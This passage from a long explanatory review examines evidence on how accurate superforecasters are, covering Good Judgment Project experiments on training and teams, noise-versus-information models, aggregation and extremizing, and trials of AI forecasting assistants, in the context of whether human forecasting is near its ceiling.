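With that correlation and bell-shaped scores, only about 40% of one year's top 2% would reach the top 2% again, and the group would lose about a fifth of its lead. This estimate is crude because the number who stay at the very top depends a lot on the exact shape of the distribution. If it is roughly right, superforecasters kept their rank better than stable skill alone would explain, so something must have improved their performance after they were chosen.

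### Elite teams and extra work

The most obvious explanation for the superforecasters' lead is that they worked in elite teams. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers calls putting the best forecasters together the "strongest intervention" and says it made them work much harder. The Association for Psychological Science reports that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions.

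Tetlock and Mellers put all of the top 2% into elite teams. This made sense for winning the tournament, but it left no comparison group of equally good forecasters outside those teams. The superforecasters' later scores therefore combine their original skill with the effect of better colleagues and greater effort. Forecasters just below the cut-off would be a partial substitute, since they were almost as accurate in the first year and did not join elite teams.

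Effort also matters among ordinary forecasters. In the 2015 study, the strongest single predictor of accuracy was how many forecasts people made per question. This number had a correlation of −0.49 with the rescaled Brier score, so people who updated more often had lower error. The average was only 1.58 forecasts per question, so many people never updated their first answer. Time spent deliberating had a correlation of −0.30 with the score, but attempting more questions made no significant difference.

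Some of the benefit of updating comes simply from having newer information. A forecaster who returns a week before an election has polls that nobody had in the spring, while someone who leaves an old forecast in place is still scored on it. To test a version of the idea that superforecasters are simply the people who kept reading the news, Mellers and colleagues repeated their analysis with only each person's first forecast on a question. The effect of updating disappeared, but accuracy was still strongly associated with intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork. So people differed in accuracy before anyone had a chance to update.

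The researchers also compared how well different kinds of information predicted accuracy. Squaring their correlations gives the share of the differences between forecasters that each kind accounts for:

| Information about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness | 0.31 | 10% |
| Training and teamwork | 0.34 | 12% |
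| Updating and deliberation time | 0.54 | 29% |
| All of these | 0.64 | 41% |

The shares overlap, so they don't add up to the total, and according to the paper they would be smaller on new data. The third row doesn't measure effort alone, because people who are good at forecasting may enjoy it more and so return more often, and more intelligent and knowledgeable forecasters did update more. But the table does show that superforecasting isn't mainly a matter of high intelligence, at least within this well-educated group. The correlation between abstract reasoning and accuracy even weakened with practice, from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50.

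General tests may measure the relevant talent poorly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a short test that researchers led by Mark Himmelstein developed for the Forecasting Research Institute. The test reportedly predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance in other settings. If this holds up, it would be a large improvement on the 10% above, and researchers could identify good forecasters before giving them elite teammates.

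Effort is a serious confound when testing whether some people have a rare gift for forecasting. It matters less in the dispute about AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is a trained team with simple tools, and the standard doesn't limit how hard the team works. Superforecasters who got ahead by checking the news every morning still showed that anyone willing to do the same could be as accurate.

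### Adjusting for difficulty and timing

Comparing raw scores is also unfair when people answer different questions on different days. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, gives the example of two weather forecasters, one predicting rain in Seattle and the other in Phoenix, where the job is easier. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather will likewise look better than someone who forecasts next week's.

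They deal with this by adapting item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. A pupil who solves hard problems can then get a higher ability estimate than one who solves the same number of easy ones. For forecasting, the model starts with the probability that a person gave to the outcome that actually occurred. It stretches this number onto a scale without end points, on which 50% becomes zero, and treats the result as

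easiness of the question at that time + (usefulness of ability × ability) + random error

A question's easiness with t days left is b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t). Here b₀ is its easiness long before the answer is known, b₁ is its easiness at the end, and b₂ controls how quickly it moves from one to the other. Questions also differ in the "usefulness of ability", with skill making a big difference on some and hardly any on others.

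Merkle and colleagues applied the model to 241 GJP forecasters who had answered nearly all of 133 yes-or-no questions. This largely avoided the problem of people choosing which questions to answer, but it made the sample less representative, because volunteers who answer nearly everything are unusually keen.

The model can rank forecasters more fairly, but it can't measure how close any of them are to the ceiling, because it sets the average ability to zero and measures everyone relative to that. The paper calls b₁ a question's "irreducible uncertainty", but b₁ is different from the irreducible error in the Brier score. The model estimates b₁ from how well these particular forecasters did at the end of a question. If all of them overlooked the same evidence, the question would look harder than it was.

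Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, used a related method to test whether skill lasts. They estimated GJP forecasters' ability from the first three years, adjusting for question difficulty, and used it to predict their Brier scores in the fourth. The estimates predicted those scores better than raw Brier scores from the same three years did. This is good evidence that the differences in skill were real, because adjusting for difficulty should have weakened the prediction if earlier success had come mainly from easy questions.

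The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, another IARPA tournament, run in 2018, also provides evidence from outside the GJP. IARPA randomly assigned volunteers to research groups so that no group could win by recruiting better people. *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) analysed one group's results and again found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. Its main sample in the first season had 326 forecasters, who had far less time to build up a record than the GJP's volunteers. A related talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021), identified past accuracy as consistently the best predictor of later accuracy.

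### Superforecasters and the general public

The GJP compared superforecasters with educated volunteers who had signed up to forecast. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with members of the public for ForecastBench, its test of AI systems, by giving both groups the same 200 questions. Some came from prediction markets, and others asked whether a regularly published figure, such as a share price, would go up. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate. The figures in *AI is Not Normal Technology* give a rough idea of the gap. AI systems that had already overtaken the median public forecaster still trailed superforecasters by about 20%, so the public must have been further behind.

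The smaller gap on ForecastBench is consistent with the GJP's gap of about 50%. ForecastBench included questions about short-term movements in share prices, many of which are close to coin tosses, so nobody can gain much of a lead on them. It also took the median of each group's answers, which cancels out many individual errors. A single member of the public would probably have trailed a single superforecaster by more.

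On the GJP's geopolitical questions, untrained individuals scored about 0.10 worse than superforecasters, and trained teams about 0.04 worse. If the groups answered questions of similar difficulty, each could have improved by at least that much, since the superforecasters were also volunteers and had no secret information. The gap between typical and exceptional forecasters is therefore large and lasting, though we can't tell exactly from the tournament records how much of it is due to talent.

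## Randomised experiments on training, teams and tools

Tournament scores depend on a forecaster's talent, training, teammates and effort. Random assignment can separate some of these effects. If researchers randomly choose who takes a course, those who take it should be about as talented as those who don't, so a lasting difference in their scores probably comes from the course. The GJP ran such experiments throughout the tournament, and other researchers have since tested software in a similar way.

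### Training and teamwork in the first two years

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years of experiments in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, they randomly divided 1,593 volunteers among nine groups, one for each combination of three training options and three ways of working. About a third had no training, a third spent about 45 minutes learning to think through different scenarios, and a third spent the same time learning about probability. Within each third, some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 that exchanged news and arguments on a website. Payment did not depend on accuracy.

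In the second year the researchers dropped scenario training and the condition in which people worked alone but could see others' forecasts. This left four groups of slightly more than 200 people each. The researchers also cut the maximum team size to 15.

The paper gives average scores for forecasts made in the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week of questions that stayed open for at least a month. The table shows the mean of those three scores, halved to fit the 0 to 1 scale.

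| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.192 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.185 | 0.175 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.162 | 0.155 | 0.140 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.185 | – | 0.170 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.143 | – | 0.140 |

In the first year, probability training reduced the error of people working alone by 0.017, and teamwork reduced the error of untrained people by 0.030. Across the groups, training and teamwork each improved accuracy in both years by far more than chance would explain. The effects remained when the researchers adjusted for how early and how often people made forecasts. Both interventions also improved discrimination, so a formula that only corrected calibration could not have produced the whole gain.

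Some people in the second year's untrained groups had taken scenario training the year before, which probably made the effect of training look smaller. Team members had a short lesson in how to criticise each other's forecasts constructively and maintain high standards of evidence, so the measured effect of teamwork includes the effect of that lesson.

### What an hour of training taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on all four years of the training experiment. The course changed from year to year but never took more than about an hour. One of its main lessons was to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event happened in them. Someone forecasting whether a government will fall by June would first look up how often similar governments fall within the same length of time. The course also covered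 averaging several estimates, using statistical models, updating on new evidence and avoiding common biases such as overconfidence. In the third year the researchers added a section on politics, covering powerful players, institutions and possible surprises.

The table compares the scores, again halved, of people who worked alone, some with training in probability and some without. From the second year, the training also included the scenario material.

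| Year | Number of people | Untrained | Trained | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 2 | 399 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 3 | 213 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 4 | 233 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

The effect appeared on four sets of questions, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, which could bias the comparison. In the first year, 152 untrained people reached that threshold but only 119 people with probability training did, although the groups had probably started at similar sizes. If less committed people in the trained group gave up, training would look more effective than it was. Mellers and colleagues kept almost everyone in their analysis of the same year and still found a clear effect, so dropout can't explain the whole effect.

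Most of the benefit of training seems to have come from its content rather than from making people try harder. Trained forecasters did make more forecasts per question in the third year (4.27 against 1.90 for untrained ones). But Chang and colleagues estimate that extra revisions accounted for roughly a fifth of the training effect in the first year, and they found no significant effect of this kind in the second or fourth. In the fourth year, trained people reported working slightly fewer hours per week than untrained people (3.7 against 4.1), though the difference was not significant.

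In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts that drew on comparison classes had the lowest error, while the political lessons showed no benefit. People may have used comparison classes mainly on questions where good ones existed, so this doesn't prove that the lesson caused the accuracy. But it fits the idea that ordinary forecasters could reduce their error by checking how often similar events happen.

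A year of taking part in the tournament seems to have helped much less than an hour of training. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.195. In the third year the veterans scored 0.18 and the newcomers 0.165, and in the fourth year prior experience again brought no significant improvement. Experience was not randomly assigned, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the veterans because the best 2% of each group had left to become superforecasters. But removing so few people would barely change a group's average, so it could not hide a large benefit. AI Impacts also puts practice last in its list of fifteen things associated with good forecasting, ranked by a rough combination of importance and confidence.

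### Whether the gains add up

The benefits of probability training and teamwork should add up if the two remove different errors, but overlap if they remove the same ones. In the first year, the separate gains summed to 0.047, and trained teams beat untrained individuals by 0.052, so the benefits roughly added up. In the second year, the separate gains summed to 0.057, but trained teams were only 0.045 ahead. The gain from training was 0.015 for people working alone and only 0.003 for people in teams. Mellers and colleagues found that this overlap was statistically significant.

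A plausible reason for the overlap is that a team needs only one person to look up how often something happens. Once that person posts the number, even teammates who didn't take the course benefit.

The combined gain of about 0.05 is close to trained teams' 0.053 lead over untrained individuals in the last three years of the tournament, so training and teamwork were probably the main reasons for that lead.

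The experiments can't show how much of superforecasters' further lead came from their teammates, because the researchers put all of the top forecasters in elite teams instead of assigning them at random. The first 60 were the five most accurate people from each of the first year's twelve groups, including the groups that traded in prediction markets. In the second year, the elite teams averaged 0.085 on the measure in the first table, against 0.140 for trained ordinary teams. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, while ordinary teams made 1.6. Mellers and colleagues liken the effect of elite teams to a "steroid injection", but this is an interpretation.

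The benefits of selection and teamwork also overlap with the benefits of aggregation. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the best method of combining forecasts from small teams of superforecasters beat the combined forecast of all the GJP's participants by about 10%. Individual superforecasters had a much larger lead over untrained people, with about half their error. The combined forecast of all participants presumably included the superforecasters, which would narrow the difference. Even so, averaging a large crowd's forecasts seems to remove many of the errors that a superforecaster avoids. Adding up the published gains from training, teams, selection and aggregation would therefore overestimate how much all four together improve on a good crowd.

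### Whether people at the top still benefit

These experiments show that ordinary forecasters can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, because they use trained teams as their standard. Their position would be harder to defend if the same interventions kept improving the best forecasters.

The GJP did not test whether training could raise the upper limit of forecasting performance. Each year the best 2% of the trained and untrained groups left to join elite teams, so from the second year the experiments measured the effect of training without these top forecasters. Chang and colleagues list more advanced training for superforecasters as a subject for future research, to see whether it could raise that limit.

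Chang and colleagues found one hint of a limit. In the first year, people who did better on reasoning tests gained less from scenario training, which the researchers think probably reflects "an accuracy ceiling for even the most skilled of the trained individuals". The evidence is weak. Neither probability training in the same year nor the combined training in the three later years showed a significant pattern of this kind. The tests also measured general reasoning, which is only loosely related to forecasting accuracy. Even if the pattern were real, it could just mean that able people already knew what the course taught.

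Good Judgment uses the GJP's experiments to argue that superforecasters perform below their best when they work largely alone and update little. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable. Teamwork helped ordinary forecasters even when they already had training, and superforecasters also have different information to share. The size of the benefit for superforecasters is uncertain because the experiments randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to teams, and superforecasters may already do alone much of what teammates do for others.

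Mellers and colleagues wrote that "no one knows how much further improvement is possible in geopolitical forecasting" and that some of their questions almost certainly contained uncertainty that nobody could remove. Their example is a question from September 2011 about whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the usual rate of such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, which counted as a yes.

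Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, as badly as someone who had given the event a 15% chance throughout. Untrained individuals did slightly better, at about 0.66. A good forecast can score badly on any single question, so this doesn't mean that training made people worse at judging the risk.

### Simple tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also allow the humans "simple automated tools". IARPA tested some of these in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which sought effective ways to combine human judgment with machine models, according to *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy*. One aim, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), was to find out whether seeing a model's predictions could improve people's forecasts. The models used past data to project future values, such as a price or a count.

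*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAGE, a system that combined human and model forecasts, outperformed a human-only baseline. It also says that people beat statistical models when an earlier method let them choose their own comparison classes from historical databases. Both results suggest that people and simple software can complement each other. But volunteers working alone and statistical models are much easier to beat than a team of superforecasters.

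### A trial of AI assistants

Schoenegger and colleagues tested a more powerful tool, a chatbot that could discuss a forecast. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people online, of whom 991 remained after exclusions. Each person forecast six quantities for December or the end of the year, including a US share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. The first used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most capable models, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. The second used the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events usually happen. The third used an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

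People who used the superforecasting assistant made forecasts with 24% less error than people who used the weak model, and those who used the deliberately biased assistant made forecasts with 28% less. Error here is the distance between the forecast and the true number, so these percentages can't be compared with the reductions in Brier score from training.

The result is hard to interpret because the biased assistant helped about as much as the superforecasting assistant. The biased assistant's forecasts were off by between 13% and 471%, while the superforecasting assistant's were off by between 4% and 55%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a forecast with a model that gives numbers may make people think more carefully. The Bitcoin question also distorted the averages. Many people's answers to it were off by several orders of magnitude, and some people may have confused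 the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. This pattern makes more sense, but the researchers decided to remove the question after seeing the data.

The weak model makes the comparison less informative too. Schoenegger and colleagues included it so that everyone would spend time with a chatbot, but this left the trial without a group of unaided people. They acknowledge that the data can't rule out that AI assistants make people forecast worse than they would alone, though they think it unlikely.

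Whether skilled people benefited matters most for the dispute about a human ceiling. The trial found that the more and less skilled halves of its participants gained equally, but it measured skill with only three yes-or-no questions, plus guesses about how other participants would answer them. People in the upper half were not significantly more accurate on the main questions, so the comparison can't show how much good forecasters gain. Some of the benefit may also have come from telling people roughly how large an unfamiliar quantity was, which a superforecaster would have looked up anyway.

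The assistants improved the crowd's forecasts less than individual forecasts. When Schoenegger and colleagues took the median answer in each group, the group with the superforecasting assistant had an error of 0.52, barely below the 0.55 of the group with the weak model. The group with the biased assistant had the lowest error, 0.41, but the highest once they removed the Bitcoin question. So an assistant that substantially improves individual forecasts may add little to a forecast that already combines many people's answers, much as training added little to teams in the GJP's second year.

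### Newer models and a moving benchmark

GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small pilot with some newer models, had less encouraging results for most people. Ming put 78 participants in teams of three, gave some teams access to one of four AI models, and asked about events on the prediction market Polymarket. She does not say that the assignment was random. People without AI scored 0.147, and the models averaged 0.055 on their own.

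Ming then grouped the 42 people who had AI by how they used it. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the model scored 0.038, better than any of the models alone. The 24 who mostly copied its answers scored 0.104, and the nine who used it to confirm what they already thought scored 0.317, worse than people without AI. Ming defined these styles after watching people work, so the scores don't show that adopting the best style would make someone accurate. The average for all 42 was about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

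Better tools can change what counts as good human performance, even though they don't automatically bring people up to the level of the tool. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess. On their account, a human could still improve a machine's play between about 1994 and 2004, but humans have been much weaker than machines since. If forecasting follows the same course, the best human teams will use AI for a period, and a comparison with unaided people will underestimate what humans can do.

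Giving a superforecaster team an AI assistant makes it harder for an AI system to outperform the team, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It does not support their claim that human performance is already near the limit. A tool that helps the team process obtainable information doesn't raise that limit, so any improvement would show that the team had room to improve without it.

Good Judgment already uses AI for tasks from writing questions to writing reports, and keeps people involved in all its client work. A trial could randomly give some superforecaster teams a current AI model and leave others with only the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. This would directly measure some of the room for improvement that remains among the best forecasters. The published trials have instead given AI to students, local adults and people recruited online.

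## Where the superforecasters' advantage comes from

Superforecasters could beat ordinary forecasters by knowing more, by having less systematic bias, or by making fewer random errors. Which of these explains their advantage matters for the dispute about a ceiling, because random errors always leave room to improve, while the information a forecaster lacked may have been impossible to get. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) uses a statistical model to separate these causes in the GJP's data.

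### Bias, information and noise

The paper introduces its terms with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance that both tosses came up heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Their answers vary from round to round, but all of this variation comes from information about the outcome.

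Another forecaster hears the results of two tosses and doesn't realise that one of them belongs to a different game. They say 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Their answers vary three times as much as those of the person who saw only the relevant toss (a variance of 0.1875 against 0.0625), but the part that tracks the outcome is no larger, so the remaining 0.125 is noise. They are completely wrong in a quarter of rounds, which gives them a Brier score of 0.25. The person who saw only the relevant toss scores 0.125. Someone who always says 25% scores 0.1875, so noise can make an informed forecaster less accurate than one who saw neither toss.

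Bias is a consistent error in one direction. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0% or 60% after seeing the first toss, so their answers average 30% instead of 25%.

For real events, the model imagines a total, Z*, of everything that counts for or against the event, including things that haven't happened yet. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of this total, Z, which they form from some of the relevant signals and some irrelevant ones. The model fixes the variance of Z* at 1 and defines three quantities:

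bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone omniscient. Noise has no upper limit. The forecaster then turns the impression Z into the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is a standard function that converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The same impression leads a better-informed forecaster to a forecast further from 50%, so an impression of 0.5 becomes 73% if information is 0.32, and 79% if it is 0.60.

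This formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. The assumption is necessary because a noisy forecaster who corrected perfectly for their noise would make the same forecasts as a noise-free forecaster who knew less.

### What the model finds

Satopää and colleagues mainly analysed forecasts in place 30 days before each question resolved, on yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days. They reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and about a fifth of them resolved "yes". The estimates below come from 140 questions, with a median of 52 superforecasters per question. The last column shows how much of the variance in each group's impressions was noise.

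| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Noise as a share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 76% |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 32% |

Ordinary forecasters expected too much change, while superforecasters had no clear bias. Superforecasters also had far less noise than the other groups, but noise still made up about a third of the variance in their impressions. Their noise estimate of 0.28 has a 95% range from about 0.15 to 0.48, and even the bottom of that range is well above zero.

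The model also estimates how much each component contributed to a group's lead. The next table converts the paper's estimates into shares of each improvement. The rows on training and teamwork use the GJP's randomised experiments.

| Comparison | Reduction in error | Due to less noise | Due to less bias | Due to more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 7% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
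| Training, for teams | 12% | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 14% | 59% | 26% | 14% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 18% | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Superforecasters over trained teams | 33% | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| Superforecasters over untrained individuals | 47% | 50% | 32% | 17% |

Noise reduction contributed most in every comparison. This was unexpected, because the GJP had designed its training to reduce biases and had thought superforecasters noticed clues that others missed. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their advantage more to avoiding random error than to reading the news unusually perceptively, and that "discipline may matter more than creativity".

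Superforecasters had almost twice as much information as untrained individuals, but information gets only a small share of the credit for their advantage because it improves a forecaster's score less when noise drowns it out. Suppose a forecaster guesses 0% or 100% at random on questions where half the events happen, and so scores 0.5. If they gain perfect information while the noise still drowns it out, their score stays at 0.5, and removing the noise then takes it to zero. If they lose the noise first, they say 50% every time and score 0.25, and gaining the information then takes it to zero. Satopää and colleagues average the results over every possible order, which in this example credits noise reduction with 0.375 and information with only 0.125.

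In the model's estimates, superforecasters also made one error worse than trained teams did. In roughly the last ten days before the answer was known, they put the chance of change too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were competing for rank. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% will score slightly better whenever it doesn't happen, which is nearly always, and may finish first if they avoid a surprise. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Of the events to which superforecasters gave an average chance of less than 5% five days before the end, 1% happened, which isn't obviously too many. If the explanation is right, though, some of the error in superforecasters' tournament scores came from competing for rank rather than from a limit on their judgment.

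### How much error the noise causes

The paper includes a formula for the expected Brier score under the model. With the estimates for superforecasters, the formula gives about 0.13. Setting their noise to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers this to about 0.10, so removing noise alone would have improved an individual superforecaster's score by roughly 0.03.

This figure is probably too high, because the model estimates superforecasters' score on these questions at 0.13, and they scored 0.08. It overstates the error of untrained individuals by a similar amount (about 0.25 instead of 0.19). If noise accounted for the same fraction of superforecasters' actual error, removing it would have improved their score by a little under 0.02.

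The mismatch also shows that the model is only an approximation. It assumes that the impressions and the imaginary total follow bell curves, that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that questions are independent. Satopää and colleagues tested it on simulated data that broke the bell-curve and independence assumptions, and it still recovered roughly the right values. The GJP's questions were also varied enough that the average correlation between forecasts on different questions was only 0.12. But the researchers acknowledge that "noise" could include systematic errors that the model doesn't describe. If the model fitted superforecasters better than ordinary forecasters, it would exaggerate how much less noisy the superforecasters were.

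Noise in the model also includes overconfidence, so some of the 0.02 to 0.03 may fall within the margin that Narayanan and Kapoor might allow for calibration.

The superforecasters scored 0.60 for information, on a scale where 1 means omniscience. The model can't show how much of the missing 0.40 was obtainable, so it can't show how close they were to the human ceiling. A better forecaster might have obtained a large part of it, or none.

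### Whether superforecasters' fine distinctions are noise

If a third of the variation in superforecasters' impressions is noise, the difference between their forecasts of 3% and 8% might mean nothing. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested this by rounding forecasts to several levels of precision, including the seven equal bands that Mellers and colleagues reported in their 2019 chapter.

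The study was mainly about intelligence reports, which often express probabilities in words instead of numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts on 380 GJP questions, divided the probability scale into bands, and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band. They then measured how much the error on each question rose. A scale with two bands corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", and one with three to low, moderate and high confidence. The official US intelligence guidelines of 2015 have seven bands of unequal width, including narrow ones for forecasts of up to 5% and of 95% or more. The table shows the median rise in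 error across questions.

| Rounding | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official bands | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 0.2% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bands | 3.6% | 11.0% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bands | 9.9% | 30.1% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy under every rounding scheme, so their fine distinctions were not just noise. The result also held when the researchers replaced each forecast with the average forecast in its band instead of the band's midpoint, so the choice of midpoints doesn't explain it.

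The study also gives average rises, which look much larger. With two bands, the superforecasters' error rises by an average of 562%. This figure averages the percentage changes on separate questions, and a tiny increase is a huge percentage when the original error is close to zero. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands makes the error about 13 times as large, but adds less than 0.005 to the Brier score. The superforecasters' overall error can't have risen by 562%, because their mean score would have had to go from 0.093 to about 0.62, and two bands round every forecast to 25% or 75%, which can't score worse than 0.5625.

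Much of the superforecasters' useful precision seems to lie near 0% and 100%. The official bands and the equal bands both divide the scale into seven, but rounding to the official bands reduces superforecasters' accuracy far less, presumably because those bands keep a 2% forecast separate from a 10% one. Telling nearly impossible events from merely unlikely ones takes skill, and it shows that noise had not obscured the superforecasters' information. But rounding tests only the distinctions superforecasters made, so it can't reveal any they missed that a better forecaster would have made.

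### Why an average is too cautious

Aggregation should remove much of the noise that remains in individual forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied the same model to combined forecasts. For untrained individuals forecasting 30 days before the answer was known, averaging reduced noise, which lowered the Brier score by 0.07, but it also added bias and lost information, which raised the score by about 0.02. The net improvement of about 0.05 was about as large as that from training and teamwork together.

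One drawback of averaging forecasts is that the result tends to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that this happens partly because the probability scale has ends. If the right answer is 99%, a random error can raise a forecast by at most one percentage point but can lower it by up to 99, so the average comes out too low. Taking the median avoids this problem, as does converting the forecasts to a scale without ends before averaging them. For example, the ordinary average of 60% and 99% is 79.5%, but averaging them on the scale that Satopää and colleagues use gives about 90%.

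The other reason, which also affects the median, is that the group has more information than any one member. Sensible forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two people each find a different, independent clue that would justify a forecast of 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone with both clues would put the odds at 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, although neither person has made a mistake. Satopää and Ungar (2015) make the general point that weighted averages need extremizing because they don't combine the information that different forecasters hold.

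Baron and colleagues extremize an average p by replacing it with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

When a is 1, the forecast stays the same, and larger values push it further from 50%. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, which is the right answer for the two people with different clues. If both had found the same clue, the right answer would still be 70%, and extremizing would add as much error as it removed in the other case. The best value of a therefore depends on how much of their information the forecasters share.

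This gives a rough test of whether a group has pooled what it knows. Baron and colleagues divided the forecasters by self-rated expertise on each of 80 questions from the tournament's first year. They looked for the value of *a* that would have given the lowest error.

| Group and method | Best value of a | Reduction in error from extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 9% |
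| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 17% |

The more expert group needed less extremizing, as we would expect if each of its members was missing less information. The best adjustment turned a median forecast of 70% into about 82% for the more expert group and 88% for the less expert one. The more expert group's mean forecast had 5% less error than the other group's before extremizing, but 6% more afterwards. A simple average can therefore make a group look less knowledgeable than it is.

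The reductions are slightly overstated because Baron and colleagues chose the parameter *a* using the same questions on which they measured the gain. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post on the practice, makes the related objection that *a* gives analysts an extra number to adjust. Leaving out one question at a time barely changed the best values of *a*, so no single surprising outcome produced them.

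### What remains after averaging superforecasters

Baron and colleagues used data from before the GJP had named any superforecasters, so their results can't show how much elite teams' forecasts needed extremizing. Satopää and colleagues came closer in their later paper, which compared simple averages of superforecasters' forecasts with more elaborate methods. One was a Bayesian method that usually extremizes, and others used past results to recalibrate the average or choose which forecasters to rely on. The simple averages did about as well as any of these methods, except shortly before the answer was known. For untrained individuals, by contrast, the Bayesian method clearly beat averaging.

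Satopää and colleagues also tested whether sharing information explains this pattern. They repeatedly formed crowds of ten, varying how many members were teammates and how many had worked alone. The Bayesian method did better relative to most simple averages when more of the crowd had worked alone. When nearly everyone came from the same team, it did worse than an average taken on the scale without ends, because it treated some of the teammates' random disagreement as separate knowledge. This supports the idea that superforecasters needed less extremizing because they had already shared what they knew. The evidence is indirect, since the test compares aggregation methods and doesn't measure the best value of a for superforecaster teams.

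The exception shortly before the answer is known also makes sense, because news arrives quickly then and some members of a team see it before others. The elaborate methods could use the resulting differences between superforecasters to improve on a simple average of their forecasts, so that average was still below the ceiling. This doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a formula that weights and recalibrates forecasts is the kind of simple tool they allow.

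Satopää and colleagues suggest that superforecasters "might even be approaching the limits of epistemic uncertainty", meaning that they had little useful public information left to add. This is unusually direct support for Narayanan and Kapoor, and it comes from a paper that Tetlock and Mellers co-wrote. The evidence is that superforecasters' disagreements looked like noise. This is good evidence that few of them knew things their teammates didn't, but weak evidence that nobody could have found more, because information they all overlooked would not have made them disagree.

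Averaging forecasts adds no new facts about the world, so any error it removes was reducible. Individual superforecasters therefore have room to improve by at least as much as averaging improves on their forecasts. This doesn't show that their team could improve further, because its combined forecast already includes that gain.

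## Comparisons with intelligence analysts, experts and prediction markets

A group with different information or methods might notice something that all superforecasters miss. Intelligence analysts read secret reports, academic specialists know their subjects in depth, and prediction market traders lose money when they are wrong, so each group might once have seemed to forecast as well as anyone could.

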